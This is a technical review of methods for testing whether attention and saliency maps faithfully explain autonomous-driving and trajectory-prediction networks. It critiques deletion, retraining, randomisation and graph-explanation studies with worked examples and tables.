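Deleting the highlighted inputs tests whether they are necessary for the prediction, and keeping only those inputs tests whether they are sufficient. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a predictor predicts that the target car will stop whenever at least one of two pedestrians is on the crosswalk. If both are there, deleting either one changes nothing, so deleting agents one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though either is sufficient for the prediction. In Sarpong and Commey's example, where the output is a product, each input is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. A single score per input can't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to run both tests.

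Sufficiency tests remove most of the scene, so they are usually more prone to the off-distribution problem. A failed test may mean that the map left out something important, or that the network behaves strangely on a nearly empty input.

### Comparing scores with output changes

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. Other measures also use their size. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, groups together several that alter inputs, record the change in output and compare it with the change that the scores would predict. Some compute a correlation between the two. This detects scores whose pattern is wrong, but it would miss scores that are all ten times too large. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as follows, uses the squared error instead:

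$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The size of $I$ can determine which method scores better. In the braking example, the gradient of 0 correctly predicts that lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.5 will have no effect, so its infidelity is 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives an average of 0.5 per unit, which predicts a change of 0.25 and has an infidelity of 0.0625. When $I$ removes the pedestrian entirely, taking $x$ from 2 to 0, the gradient's infidelity is 1 and that of integrated gradients is 0. Large changes are usually the relevant ones for a whole pedestrian or car, but they are also the most likely to give the network inputs unlike its training data.

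Another check is whether the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrated gradients passes this check by construction, apart from numerical error. However, the check cannot detect scores assigned to the wrong agents, because swapping the scores of a cyclist and a parked van does not change the sum.

### The SaCo objection to cumulative removal

In a deletion curve, the lowest-ranked inputs are deleted only after all the others. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that this mixes the effects of different inputs. In one photograph of a linnet, deleting the top 30% of pixels cut the network's confidence by more than 0.9 and further deletions had little effect, whether the ranking came from a leading saliency method, raw attention or random numbers. On three image datasets, random rankings had deletion scores comparable to those of published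 methods and better than some of them. Integrated gradients performed best when the highest-scored pixels were deleted first and worst when the lowest-scored were deleted first.

Their alternative, SaCo, sorts the pixels by score into $K$ groups of equal size and deletes each group separately from the intact image. For every pair of groups, it takes the difference between their total scores and counts it as positive if deleting the higher-scored group affected the network's confidence at least as much as deleting the other, and as negative otherwise. The final value is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random scores average about 0.

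The same calculation works for agents. Suppose the earlier van, cyclist and oncoming car have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and deleting them one at a time moves the predicted path by 0.06, 0.6 and 0.1 metres. The van has the highest weight but the smallest effect, so its pairings with the cyclist and the car contribute −0.3 and −0.5. The cyclist has both a higher weight and a larger effect than the car, so that pair contributes +0.2. Ignoring signs, the differences total 1, so SaCo is −0.6 and the attention weights clearly fail the test.

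Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to three vision transformers on ImageNet with ten groups. Attention weights from the last layer scored 0.18. Combining attention from all layers scored 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer's weights scored 0.38, and doing both scored 0.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. These results support using gradients together with attention, as the violation test did for Liu and colleagues, but they don't support assuming that every saliency method is more faithful than attention.

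One weakness of SaCo is that its rankings depend on how many groups the pixels are divided into. With five groups, raw attention scored 0.3200 and ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.3178. With 20 groups, raw attention fell to 0.1411 and ATTCAT rose to 0.3617. SaCo also deletes each group separately, so it would underrate the two pedestrians, either of whom is enough to stop the car. And it still replaces pixels, though fewer at a time. Wu and colleagues found that SaCo's scores correlate only weakly with those of older measures (0.18 to 0.22), which they take as evidence that it measures something the others don't. That seems likely, but a low correlation can't show which measure is right.

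### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues address the off-distribution problem by retraining. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does much worse than one trained on randomly altered images, the highest-scored pixels carry information not available elsewhere. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

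The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better. One averages the squared maps, and the other computes their variance across the copies. Averaging the maps without squaring them did worse than using a single map, so adding noise was not enough to improve the results.

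Retraining controls for strange inputs, but it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the original network relied on one of two pedestrians, and the map correctly highlighted that one. If the retrained network learns to use the other pedestrian, accuracy stays high after the first is removed, and the test wrongly suggests that the map was unfaithful.

ROAR is a good guide to which inputs carry information about the answer, but a poorer guide to which inputs a particular trained network uses. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference. They built a dataset with 16 inputs, all containing a shared noise term, and put the signal in only four of them. A ranking that put the other 12 first looked bad under ROAR, as they intended, because accuracy didn't drop until the retrained model began to lose the four informative inputs. Without retraining,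 accuracy dropped early, which they treat as a fault of the test without retraining. But a linear model can use the other 12 inputs to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so a model trained on all 16 would depend on them.

The deletions can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, a cyclist-shaped hole still indicates a cyclist. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes later variants, including Eval-X, which uses a substitute network trained with each pixel masked at a probability of 50%. For a trajectory predictor, one could randomly drop agents while training the predictor itself. Deletion tests could then be run on the deployed predictor, which would already have been trained on scenes with missing agents.

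### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recompute the map. They also train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that looks the same in either comparison can't help a developer find out what the network learned.

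Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, however many layers were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the formula multiplies by the input. The signs of the scores, however, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. Anyone judging by eye, or from a map without signs, would have missed this change.

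This check deletes no pixels, so it avoids the off-distribution problem in the input, but it puts the network itself into an unnatural state. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two ways it misleads. First, the usual measure of image similarity gives its best result to maps of pure noise, because two noisy maps never resemble each other, so a method can improve its result by being noisier. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network working as before. If the lower layers do not respond to an empty patch of road, no change above them can make the patch affect the output, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Residual connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. In one network with these connections, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated.

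In Binder and colleagues' deletion tests, which replaced patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of Adebayo and colleagues' ranking. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on a modified check with specially designed tasks. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation stayed the same once every layer was random, so the original objection to guided backpropagation still applies. But the randomization check is better for identifying possible problems with a method than for ranking methods, especially on predictors with many residual connections.

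### What no method can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that inferring a model's behavior from the scores of a complete and linear saliency method can do no better than random guessing. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

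A braking model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose braking is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Completeness makes the score 1, whatever the model does in between. Braking could rise steadily, with a slope of 1/2 at $x = 2$. It could level off at $x = 1$, as in the earlier example, with a slope of 0. Or it could climb to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$ and then fall, with a slope of −1, so that bringing the pedestrian slightly closer would reduce braking. The score is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use it to predict what a small change would do.

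The plain gradient does distinguish them. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it fails on the question that integrated gradients handles well. The theorem also concerns what can happen within a class of models and doesn't establish how often the scores mislead on trained trajectory predictors. A developer who wants to know what happens at $x = 1.5$ can run the network at 1.5, but this is less useful to an accident investigator who has only a stored heat map.

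*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another. The order of two such features is effectively random. Two cars driving in convoy come close to this condition, so one training run might produce a predictor that relies on the leading car and another run a predictor that relies on the follower. The paper's remedy is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. This makes the ranking more stable, but an investigator needs to understand the particular model that was running in the vehicle under investigation, and the average may not describe that model.

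### A test on driving images

Zhu and colleagues applied deletion tests to a vision transformer that takes a single road image and predicts which one or more of four actions are possible: moving forward, slowing down, turning left or turning right. The labelled dataset, BDD-OIA, contains about 22,000 images of complicated scenes with more than five pedestrians or more than five vehicles.

SNNA first multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, the correction that exposed the parked van earlier. It then multiplies by the gradient for the chosen action, keeps the positive part, adds a term for the residual connection and combines the layers. Finally, it multiplies the result by a gradient averaged over five noisy copies of the image to suppress scattered bright pixels.

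They compared six ways of ranking image patches on 1,000 test images by masking up to the top 20%. They masked patches by filling them with the image's average colour, replacing their internal vectors (tokens) with zeros, or setting the attention on them to zero. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Average colour | Zeroed tokens | Zeroed attention |
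|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 672.95 | 680.97 | 711.05 |
| Attention times its gradient | 669.80 | 666.00 | 672.55 |
| Attention with vector lengths | 661.15 | 658.38 | 652.80 |
| Attention and gradients, all layers | 654.52 | 652.55 | 653.22 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 651.65 | 653.10 | 656.40 |
| SNNA | 644.45 | 643.02 | 649.67 |

Raw attention came last under every kind of masking, and taking vector lengths into account improved on it each time. This is evidence that the corrections developed for language models also work for road scenes, though the margins are modest. SNNA's area is 4% below that of raw attention with average-colour masking and 9% below it with zeroed attention, and SNNA leads the next best method by about 0.5% to 1.5%. The order of the methods in the middle depends on the masking. Attention with vector lengths ranks fourth in the first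 two columns and second in the third.

Zhu and colleagues didn't include a random ranking, so a reader can't tell how much of the accuracy loss came from masking the right patches and how much from masking any patches at all. They didn't retrain the network either, though they chose the three kinds of masking with the off-distribution problem in mind. They acknowledge that nobody has labelled which pixels are noise, and they leave the faithfulness of the highlighted pixels to future research. Their network selects an action rather than predicting a path, so they didn't have to choose which time step or coordinate to explain.

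Ayyar and colleagues did include a random map in later tests, but those tests used ordinary photographs. In their 2026 checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability, meaning how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Zhu and colleagues report two measures, the area in the table and a logarithmic version of the accuracy loss, but both come from the same deletions and neither measures stability.

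## Tests that delete what the attention map highlights

A direct test of a driving network's attention map is to delete what it highlights and run the network again. If the steering or the predicted path stays the same, the highlight was probably misleading. Three studies published between 2017 and 2022 did this, and a fourth redesigned the network so that objects outside the highlighted areas would have little influence on it. All four are open loop, so no car drove on the altered outputs.

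### Highlighted patches that don't affect steering

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer using images from one camera behind the windscreen. An image network turns each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 numbers per cell. The attention step gives each cell a weight and multiplies the cell's numbers by it. An LSTM then uses the result to compute how sharply to turn. The driving recordings total about 16 hours and come from Comma.ai, Udacity and HCE, a Hyundai research centre.

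The attention maps usually contain several bright patches, or blobs, and Kim and Canny tested each one separately. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and sampled 500 random points from it, with more points where attention was high. A clustering algorithm then grouped points that were close in space and time. For each group, they drew a boundary around the points, blacked out the image inside it, and ran the network again. They kept the blobs that affected the result and removed the rest from the map as spurious.

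The share of spurious blobs was 62% on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on the HCE recordings. Kim and Canny nevertheless call attention maps suitable explanations of the network's behaviour. They argue that attention makes a first pass over the image and has to pick out everything that might matter. For example, it highlights trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers determine whether there is a sign. This sensibly explains why the maps are too broad, but it also means that the unfiltered map is a list of candidates, most of which had no effect.

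They also found that adding attention barely affected accuracy. The average steering error on the Comma.ai test data was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees for three versions of the network with attention, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it. Accuracy is therefore little reason to avoid attention, but this result isn't evidence that the maps are faithful. The three versions were trained with different penalties that push attention to spread more or less widely over the image. Their maps look clearly different even though they steer about equally well, so steering accuracy can't be used to decide which map to believe.

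The 62% figure is less reliable than it looks. Kim and Canny don't say how large an effect a blob needed to avoid being called spurious. They also describe setting the blob's attention weights to zero in their introduction, but setting its pixels to zero in their method section. Zeroing the weights removes only what those cells pass on, whereas zeroing the pixels also changes the features of neighbouring cells and makes the network recompute its attention over the whole image. A black patch on a road is also an off-distribution input, so some blobs may have counted as non-spurious only because the network reacted to the patch.

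The method section also defines a blob's effect as the loss of accuracy when the blob is removed, measured against the human driver's steering. Under that rule, a highlighted shadow that pulled the steering the wrong way would count as spurious even though the network clearly used it, because removing it improves the steering.

The study most needs a comparison with patches of the same size from unhighlighted parts of the image. About 40% of the highlighted blobs affected the result. If only 5% of unhighlighted patches did, the attention map would be a useful guide despite its false alarms, but if 40% did, it would be no better than chance. Without that comparison, the filter can only identify highlights that don't matter and will miss anything important that isn't highlighted.

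### Forcing the scene through the attention map

Another way to deal with spurious highlights is to build a network that can use only what its attention map highlights. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) tried this at Waymo. It started from ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a self-driving car's path from overhead drawings of the scene. The drawings cover 80 by 80 metres and show the lanes, speed limits, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. When ordinary attention was added to this network, the maps highlighted nearly everything that might be relevant, and the planned paths became less accurate.

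Their own design has two routes. Dense information that is hard to compress, such as the geometry of the lanes, goes straight to the part of the network that generates the path. The full scene goes through an attention step over a grid of 50 by 50 cells, which the network then squeezes into a single vector:

$$z = \sum_i g\big([\alpha_i f_i \,;\, v_i]\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of cell $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, $v_i$ is a code for its position and $g$ is a small network. If $\alpha_i$ is zero, the cell adds an amount that depends only on its position. Other road users can affect the path generator only through $z$. An ordinary attention map does not guarantee this. The design did not reduce accuracy, and the planned paths were slightly better than those of the original ChauffeurNet.

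This assurance has gaps. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, and a small weight on a long vector can still affect the prediction, as with the cyclist and the parked van. More seriously, the image network that computes $f_i$ takes in a wide area, so the vector in one cell can already carry information about a car many cells away. Restricting which grid cells the predictor uses therefore doesn't restrict which objects influence it. One version of the network tended to highlight the spaces between objects, which made it unclear which object a highlight stood for. Adding the position code moved the highlights closer to the objects, by Kim and Bansal's reading of the maps, but made the paths slightly less accurate.

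Lane information bypasses the bottleneck, so a map that is dark over a sharp bend doesn't show that the bend had no effect on the prediction.

Kim and Bansal used entropy, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, to measure how concentrated their maps are. Entropy is about 7.8 when the weight is spread evenly over all 2,500 cells and 0 when a single cell has all of it. Low entropy makes a map easier to read. But a map with all its weight in one cell on the wrong car would also have an entropy of 0, so entropy can't replace a test of faithfulness.

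They also edited some scenes. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the highlight moved to a stop sign, and when they changed a red light to green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. They take this as a sign that the network focuses on the correct cues. The test shows that the attention responds sensibly to the scene, but it only compares one map with another. Comparing the maps with changes in the planned path would be more useful.

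At some intersections, the maps barely highlighted the oncoming lanes, which any driver should check before turning. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the driving network failed to use the right cue or the attention map failed to explain what the network did. Their design also allows a third explanation, that information about the lanes arrived by the direct route. Editing a scene to add an oncoming car could help to separate these. If the path changes but the map doesn't highlight the car, the map has missed something the network used. If the path doesn't change either, the network is dangerously ignoring the car, and the map correctly shows this.

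### Whether a higher score means a bigger change

In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues at Motional (2022) compared each agent's attention score with the effect of deleting that agent. They wanted to identify the agents likely to affect the ego vehicle so that a planner could devote more computing time to them. One advantage of attention scores is that they don't require anyone to label the agents by hand.

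Their predictor is LaneGCN, which updates the ego vehicle's vector $x_i$ by adding a message from every other agent $j$:

$$y_i = x_i W_0 + \sum_j g(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \lVert g(x_i, x_j) \rVert$$

The function $g$ is a small network that also receives the relative position of the two agents, and $W_0$ is a learned matrix. The importance score $\gamma_{ij}$ is the length of the message. It reflects the size of what an agent adds, so it is close to the corrected measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used on BERT. LaneGCN has no softmax, so it has no attention weights of the usual kind. Hazard and colleagues give a version of the score for transformers but made all their measurements on LaneGCN. Their results are therefore evidence about message lengths, and only weak evidence about the raw weights in most attention maps.

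They ran the network on 2,000 random samples from nuPlan, a driving dataset, and predicted the ego vehicle's path for eight seconds. In each sample they ranked the other agents by normalised score, removed one and measured how far the predicted path moved. They then correlated the removed agent's score with the size of the change. The table also lists the square of each correlation beside the R-squared they reported.

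| Agent removed | Correlation with change in path | Its square | Reported R-squared | Correlation with change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.477 | 0.23 | 0.128 | 0.228 |
| Second highest | 0.341 | 0.12 | 0.073 | 0.116 |
| Third highest | 0.211 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| All agents at once | 0.200 | 0.04 | 0.117 | 0.040 |

R-squared is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. In an ordinary fit with one input, it equals the square of the correlation. The reported R-squared is lower than that in the first three rows and higher in the last, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two figures are consistent in a separate comparison of ways to combine LaneGCN's two attention layers, where the last layer alone has a correlation of 0.512 and an R-squared of 0.262. The main experiment also uses the last layer by default, so it is unclear why the correlation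 there is 0.477. Depending on which figure is right, the score accounts for somewhere between an eighth and a quarter of the variation in how far the path moves.

A correlation of 0.477 is moderate. If the scores and changes followed a joint normal distribution, and we compared the top-scoring agents from two random samples, the agent with the higher score would also produce the larger change about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only a rough guide because the real changes aren't normally distributed. Most were small, but some reached 20 metres, and a few changes that large can raise or lower a correlation considerably. A rank correlation would have been safer because it is less sensitive to extreme values.

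These correlations also compare different scenes, whereas a person looking at an attention map wants to compare agents within one scene. Suppose that in a quiet scene the two highest scores are 0.2 and 0.1, and removing each of those agents in turn moves the path by 0.1 and 0.3 metres respectively. In a busy scene the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the path moves by 1 and 1.5 metres. The top-scoring agent has a higher score and a larger effect in the busy scene, but in both scenes removing the second-ranked agent moves the path further. Hazard and colleagues conclude that the network rightly gives more attention to the most important agents. They don't report how often the top-scoring agent in a scene was the one whose removal moved the path furthest, which would be more direct evidence.

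Hazard and colleagues support their conclusion with the fall in correlation from the first agent to the third. But a correlation measures how closely two quantities follow each other, not how large an effect is. The third-highest score in a scene can't exceed the second, so it varies over a narrower range, which usually lowers a correlation by itself. The low figure for removing everyone is hard to interpret for the same reason. They read it as a sign that attention on the lower-scoring agents matters less, but it would also be low if the agents' effects overlapped or partly cancelled.

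Deleting an agent rarely changed the direction of the predicted path much. The median change was 0.002 radians, or about a tenth of a degree, the 90th percentile was 2.5 degrees, and the largest was 16 degrees. Big changes came when the most probable path switched, for example to the other branch of a fork or into the next lane. The measure can therefore exaggerate small changes in probability and miss large ones. If deleting a car lowers the probability of going left from 51% to 49%, the most probable path switches and the measured change is large, but if it lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, the most probable path is still the left one and the car seems not to matter.

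The two attention layers often disagree. In half of the samples, at least one agent's normalised score differed by 0.371 or more between them, while the median for the highest score in a scene was only 0.165. Even so, the correlation was nearly the same, from 0.498 to 0.524, whether the scores came from the last layer, the average of both layers or the larger of the two. Hazard and colleagues see this as a sign that their method is robust, but it may equally mean that a correlation of about 0.5 is too coarse a measure to distinguish better maps from worse ones.

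A moderate correlation is useful for the job Hazard and colleagues had in mind. A planner that gives extra computing time to the three agents with the highest scores will do better than one that picks agents at random, and it can tolerate frequent mistakes. But an investigator trying to find out whether a particular cyclist affected a particular path can't rely on scores that are often wrong.

### Whether the highlighted connections are enough

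All the tests so far check whether the highlighted inputs are necessary. *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) also tests whether they are sufficient. Its predictor represents a nuScenes scene as a graph whose nodes are vehicles, pedestrians and 20-metre lane segments. Edges connect nodes that may affect each other, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle less than 20 metres apart. One attention step weighs neighbours of the same type against each other, and a further step weighs the types. The attention map combines both sets of weights.

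They compared this map with GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, which are networks that pass information along the edges of a graph. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that still gives the original prediction. It assigns every edge a number between 0 and 1, weakens the edges accordingly, runs the network, and adjusts the numbers over many rounds. Leaving out a similar mask for the nodes' features, the quantity it minimises in this study is

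$$\mathcal{L} = \text{dist}(y, \hat{y}) + \alpha_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \alpha_2 H(M),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original path, $y$ is the path with the edges weakened and $M$ is the list of edge numbers. The first term keeps the path where it was. The second penalises the total of the edge numbers, so the method discards edges it can do without. The last is an entropy term that pushes each number towards 0 or 1. The search has to start afresh for every scene, so it takes far longer than reading off attention weights.

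Carrasco Limeros and colleagues scored both methods by three measures, treating an edge as highlighted if its value was at least 0.8:

- Fidelity+ is the share of scenes in which the prediction changes after the highlighted edges are gone. A high value is good, because it means that they were necessary.
- Fidelity− is the share of scenes in which the prediction changes when only the highlighted edges remain. A low value is good, because it means that they were sufficient.
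- Sparsity is the average share of the graph that isn't highlighted.

| Method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The paper notes only that the two methods score similarly, but under its own definition a Fidelity− of 0.96 is a very bad result. It means that the edges attention highlights reproduce the original prediction on their own in only 4% of scenes. The edges GNNExplainer highlights do so in 3%.

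GNNExplainer's result is odd because its search aims to keep the path unchanged. The cut-off at 0.8 may be responsible, because an edge with a value of 0.5 still passes on part of its information during the search, but the test removes it completely. Funke, Khosla and colleagues criticise the general approach behind GNNExplainer for not ensuring that its explanations are valid, sparse or robust to changes in the input. The penalty terms here help with sparsity, but they don't guarantee that the explanation still works after the cut-off. Alternatively, the table may give the complement of Fidelity− by mistake, in which case the result would be excellent rather than very bad. The text doesn't discuss the values, so a reader can't rule this out.

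The scores also depend on how close two paths must be to count as the same. As the paper defines them, both fidelity measures test whether two predictions are exactly equal, and almost any deletion moves a path slightly. Under that rule Fidelity+ should also be close to 1, unless many scenes had no highlighted edges that could affect the path. Values of 0.57 and 0.47 suggest that small differences were allowed, but the paper doesn't state a tolerance, so the poor Fidelity− could reflect anything from trivial shifts to entirely different routes.

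Attention's higher Fidelity+ doesn't clearly make it a better explanation than GNNExplainer's either. Going by the sparsity figures, attention highlights 36% of the graph and GNNExplainer 19%, so the test deletes about twice as much for attention and is more likely to change the prediction. A fair comparison would delete equal numbers of edges and include a random selection of the same size. Off-distribution inputs are a bigger worry in the sufficiency test, which removes most of the graph.

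### Lanes and neighbours

Another experiment in the same study may explain why the highlighted edges weren't enough. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues imitated a faulty perception system by hiding some of the lanes, or some of the other agents' recorded time steps, and measured the error again. The figures are minADE over five paths, in metres.

| Share still visible | Lanes hidden | Other agents hidden |
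|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

Removing all the other agents raises the error by 0.11 metres, while removing all the lanes raises it by 1.45 metres. Removing 5% of the lanes raises it nearly as much as removing all the other agents. Part of the difference is probably due to the predictor's design, because it chooses among routes along the lane graph and has little else to use without it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that the target's past motion and the shape of the road are enough to infer most paths, and that nuScenes contains too few scenes in which interactions are crucial.

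Their published attention pictures, however, show lines from the target to vehicles and pedestrians. They chose to display these interactions after finding that lanes were the most influential nodes. The pictures show which agents matter most compared with other agents, but a reader could easily conclude that traffic determined the path, when it made only a small difference to accuracy in the average scene.

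The pictures also show strong highlights on pedestrians standing on the sidewalk and vehicles that take no part in the manoeuvre. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that the predictor may use people on the sidewalk to infer where the road ends, because the map describes each lane only by its centre line. If so, the highlights on pedestrians are faithful even though they look implausible. The researchers didn't test this, but it would be fairly easy to add the road edges to the map, retrain the predictor and check whether the highlights fade.

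The small rise in error doesn't prove that the predictor ignores traffic. As *What Do They See?* (2026) notes, minADE measures accuracy against the true path, not influence on the output. Deleting an agent can shift probability from one path to another, but minADE stays the same if the closest of the five paths doesn't change. Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found that in newer predictors some neighbours improve the prediction and many others harm it, in nearly equal measure, so removing all neighbours at once hides both effects. This fits with the weaker correlations that Hazard and colleagues found for changes in error, which fell from 0.228 for the top agent to 0.044 for the third.

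### Inputs that can replace one another

Deletion tests are better at showing that a network used an object than that it didn't. If the predicted path changes when a car is removed from an otherwise ordinary scene, the network was using that car. If the path doesn't change, the network may not have used the car, or it may have had another source for the same information. For example, when either of two pedestrians is enough to make a car stop, deleting one of them may not change the prediction.

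When Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid one lane segment on the route the target actually took, the predictions barely changed. When they hid more of the route, the predictions switched to another plausible route if there was one. Someone who deleted the segments one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the predictor's error more than doubles without lanes.

In one scene, hiding the whole route made most of the predicted paths slow down sharply, apparently because the predictor had begun to follow the vehicle in front. That vehicle may have had little influence on the predictions while the lanes were visible.

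The other tests have the same problem. A road usually has lane markings on both sides, and a network that can steer by either will steer the same way when Kim and Canny black out one of them. So some of their 62% could be blobs the network did use. In Hazard and colleagues' test, removing the nearest car in a stopped queue leaves another a few metres further on. The ego vehicle still has to brake, so the path moves only a little, and a high attention score on the removed car looks like an error.

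GNNExplainer fails differently because its size penalty favors keeping only one of two inputs that carry the same information. The input it keeps may be sufficient for the prediction, but deleting that input would change nothing because the predictor could still use the other one. This lowers Fidelity+ even when the explanation is good. An attention map that highlighted both inputs would score better on Fidelity+ and worse on sparsity. The table shows that pattern, though the difference in the amount deleted could also produce it.

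Deleting inputs in groups would catch such cases, but ten agents form 1,023 groups, and a scene with lanes has far more. A researcher who already suspects which inputs duplicate each other, such as all the cars in a queue or both markings of a lane, can test fewer groups.

Researchers can also change an input instead of removing it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues put a stopped vehicle in front of the target, and most of the predicted paths turned right instead of going straight. In another scene, they redirected a bicycle to cross the target's path and removed the vehicle ahead. Eight of the ten predicted paths slowed drastically. When they left the vehicle ahead in place, the paths still slowed but tended to follow it. Edits like these show how the predictor responds to an agent, such as by braking or turning. But they take more work to set up than deletions, and these results come from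 a handful of hand-picked scenes.

The size of a change in metres is also a crude measure of danger. A half-metre shift towards a cyclist can be dangerous, while a ten-metre shift may only mean that the car takes the other, equally safe branch of a fork. Hazard and colleagues used the ego vehicle's predicted path in place of its plan and left tests with a real planner for future work.

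## Attention as a guide to relevant vehicles in closed-loop driving

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a planner's attention weights reliably identify the most relevant vehicle in a scene. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tested that planner's successor and found that attention often highlights objects that have no effect on its driving and misses others that do. Both studies used CARLA, a driving simulator in which researchers can add and remove vehicles, but they measured relevance differently, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

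### How PlanT ranks vehicles

A planner predicts the ego vehicle's own path, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. PlanT predicts this path from a list of objects instead of an image. The list contains every vehicle within 30 metres and the next two segments of the route. Each object has six numbers, which include its position, orientation and size, as well as its speed if it is a vehicle. The simulator supplies these values exactly, so perception errors can't affect the results.

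PlanT turns each object into a vector and passes information between the vectors through eight layers, each with eight attention heads. One extra vector, which doesn't represent any object, collects information from the rest, and a decoder turns it into four future positions. Renz and colleagues score a vehicle $o$ by adding up all the attention weights that this summary vector $c$ puts on it:

$$s_o = \sum_{l=1}^{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8} A^{(l,h)}_{c,o}$$

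Here $A^{(l,h)}_{c,o}$ is the weight in layer $l$ and head $h$, so each score is a sum of 64 weights. Computing the scores takes only one run of the network. Like other attention maps, they leave out the value vectors and ignore the mixing between layers. The state of the traffic light bypasses attention and goes straight to the decoder. When PlanT stops at a red light, the scores therefore still rank the surrounding vehicles and do not show that the light was the reason.

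PlanT learned to drive by imitating the expert, a rule-based program that also has access to the other vehicles' actions. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes in CARLA, PlanT's average driving score was 81.36 and the expert's was 76.91. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. According to the *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (2022), this factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

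### Letting the expert drive with one vehicle in view

To test the ranking, Renz and colleagues run PlanT on the full scene without carrying out its plan, and select the highest-scoring vehicle. The expert then drives, but checks for collisions only with that vehicle. The Relative Filtered Driving Score (RFDS) is the restricted expert's driving score as a percentage of its score when it checks every vehicle.

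The PlanT paper compares PlanT's attention with two other ways of ranking vehicles. One always picks the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. The other uses PlanCNN, an image network that was trained on the same driving data and takes an overhead drawing of the objects as input. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so the researchers erased one vehicle at a time from the drawing and ranked the vehicles by how far each erasure moved the planned positions.

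| Ranking | RFDS |
|---|---|
| Closest vehicle | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN, erasing vehicles | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT, summed attention | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

If the restriction's only effect were extra collisions with vehicles, PlanT's very high score of 96.82 would correspond to one extra collision on about three of the 36 routes, and the score for the closest vehicle to more than two extra collisions on every route.

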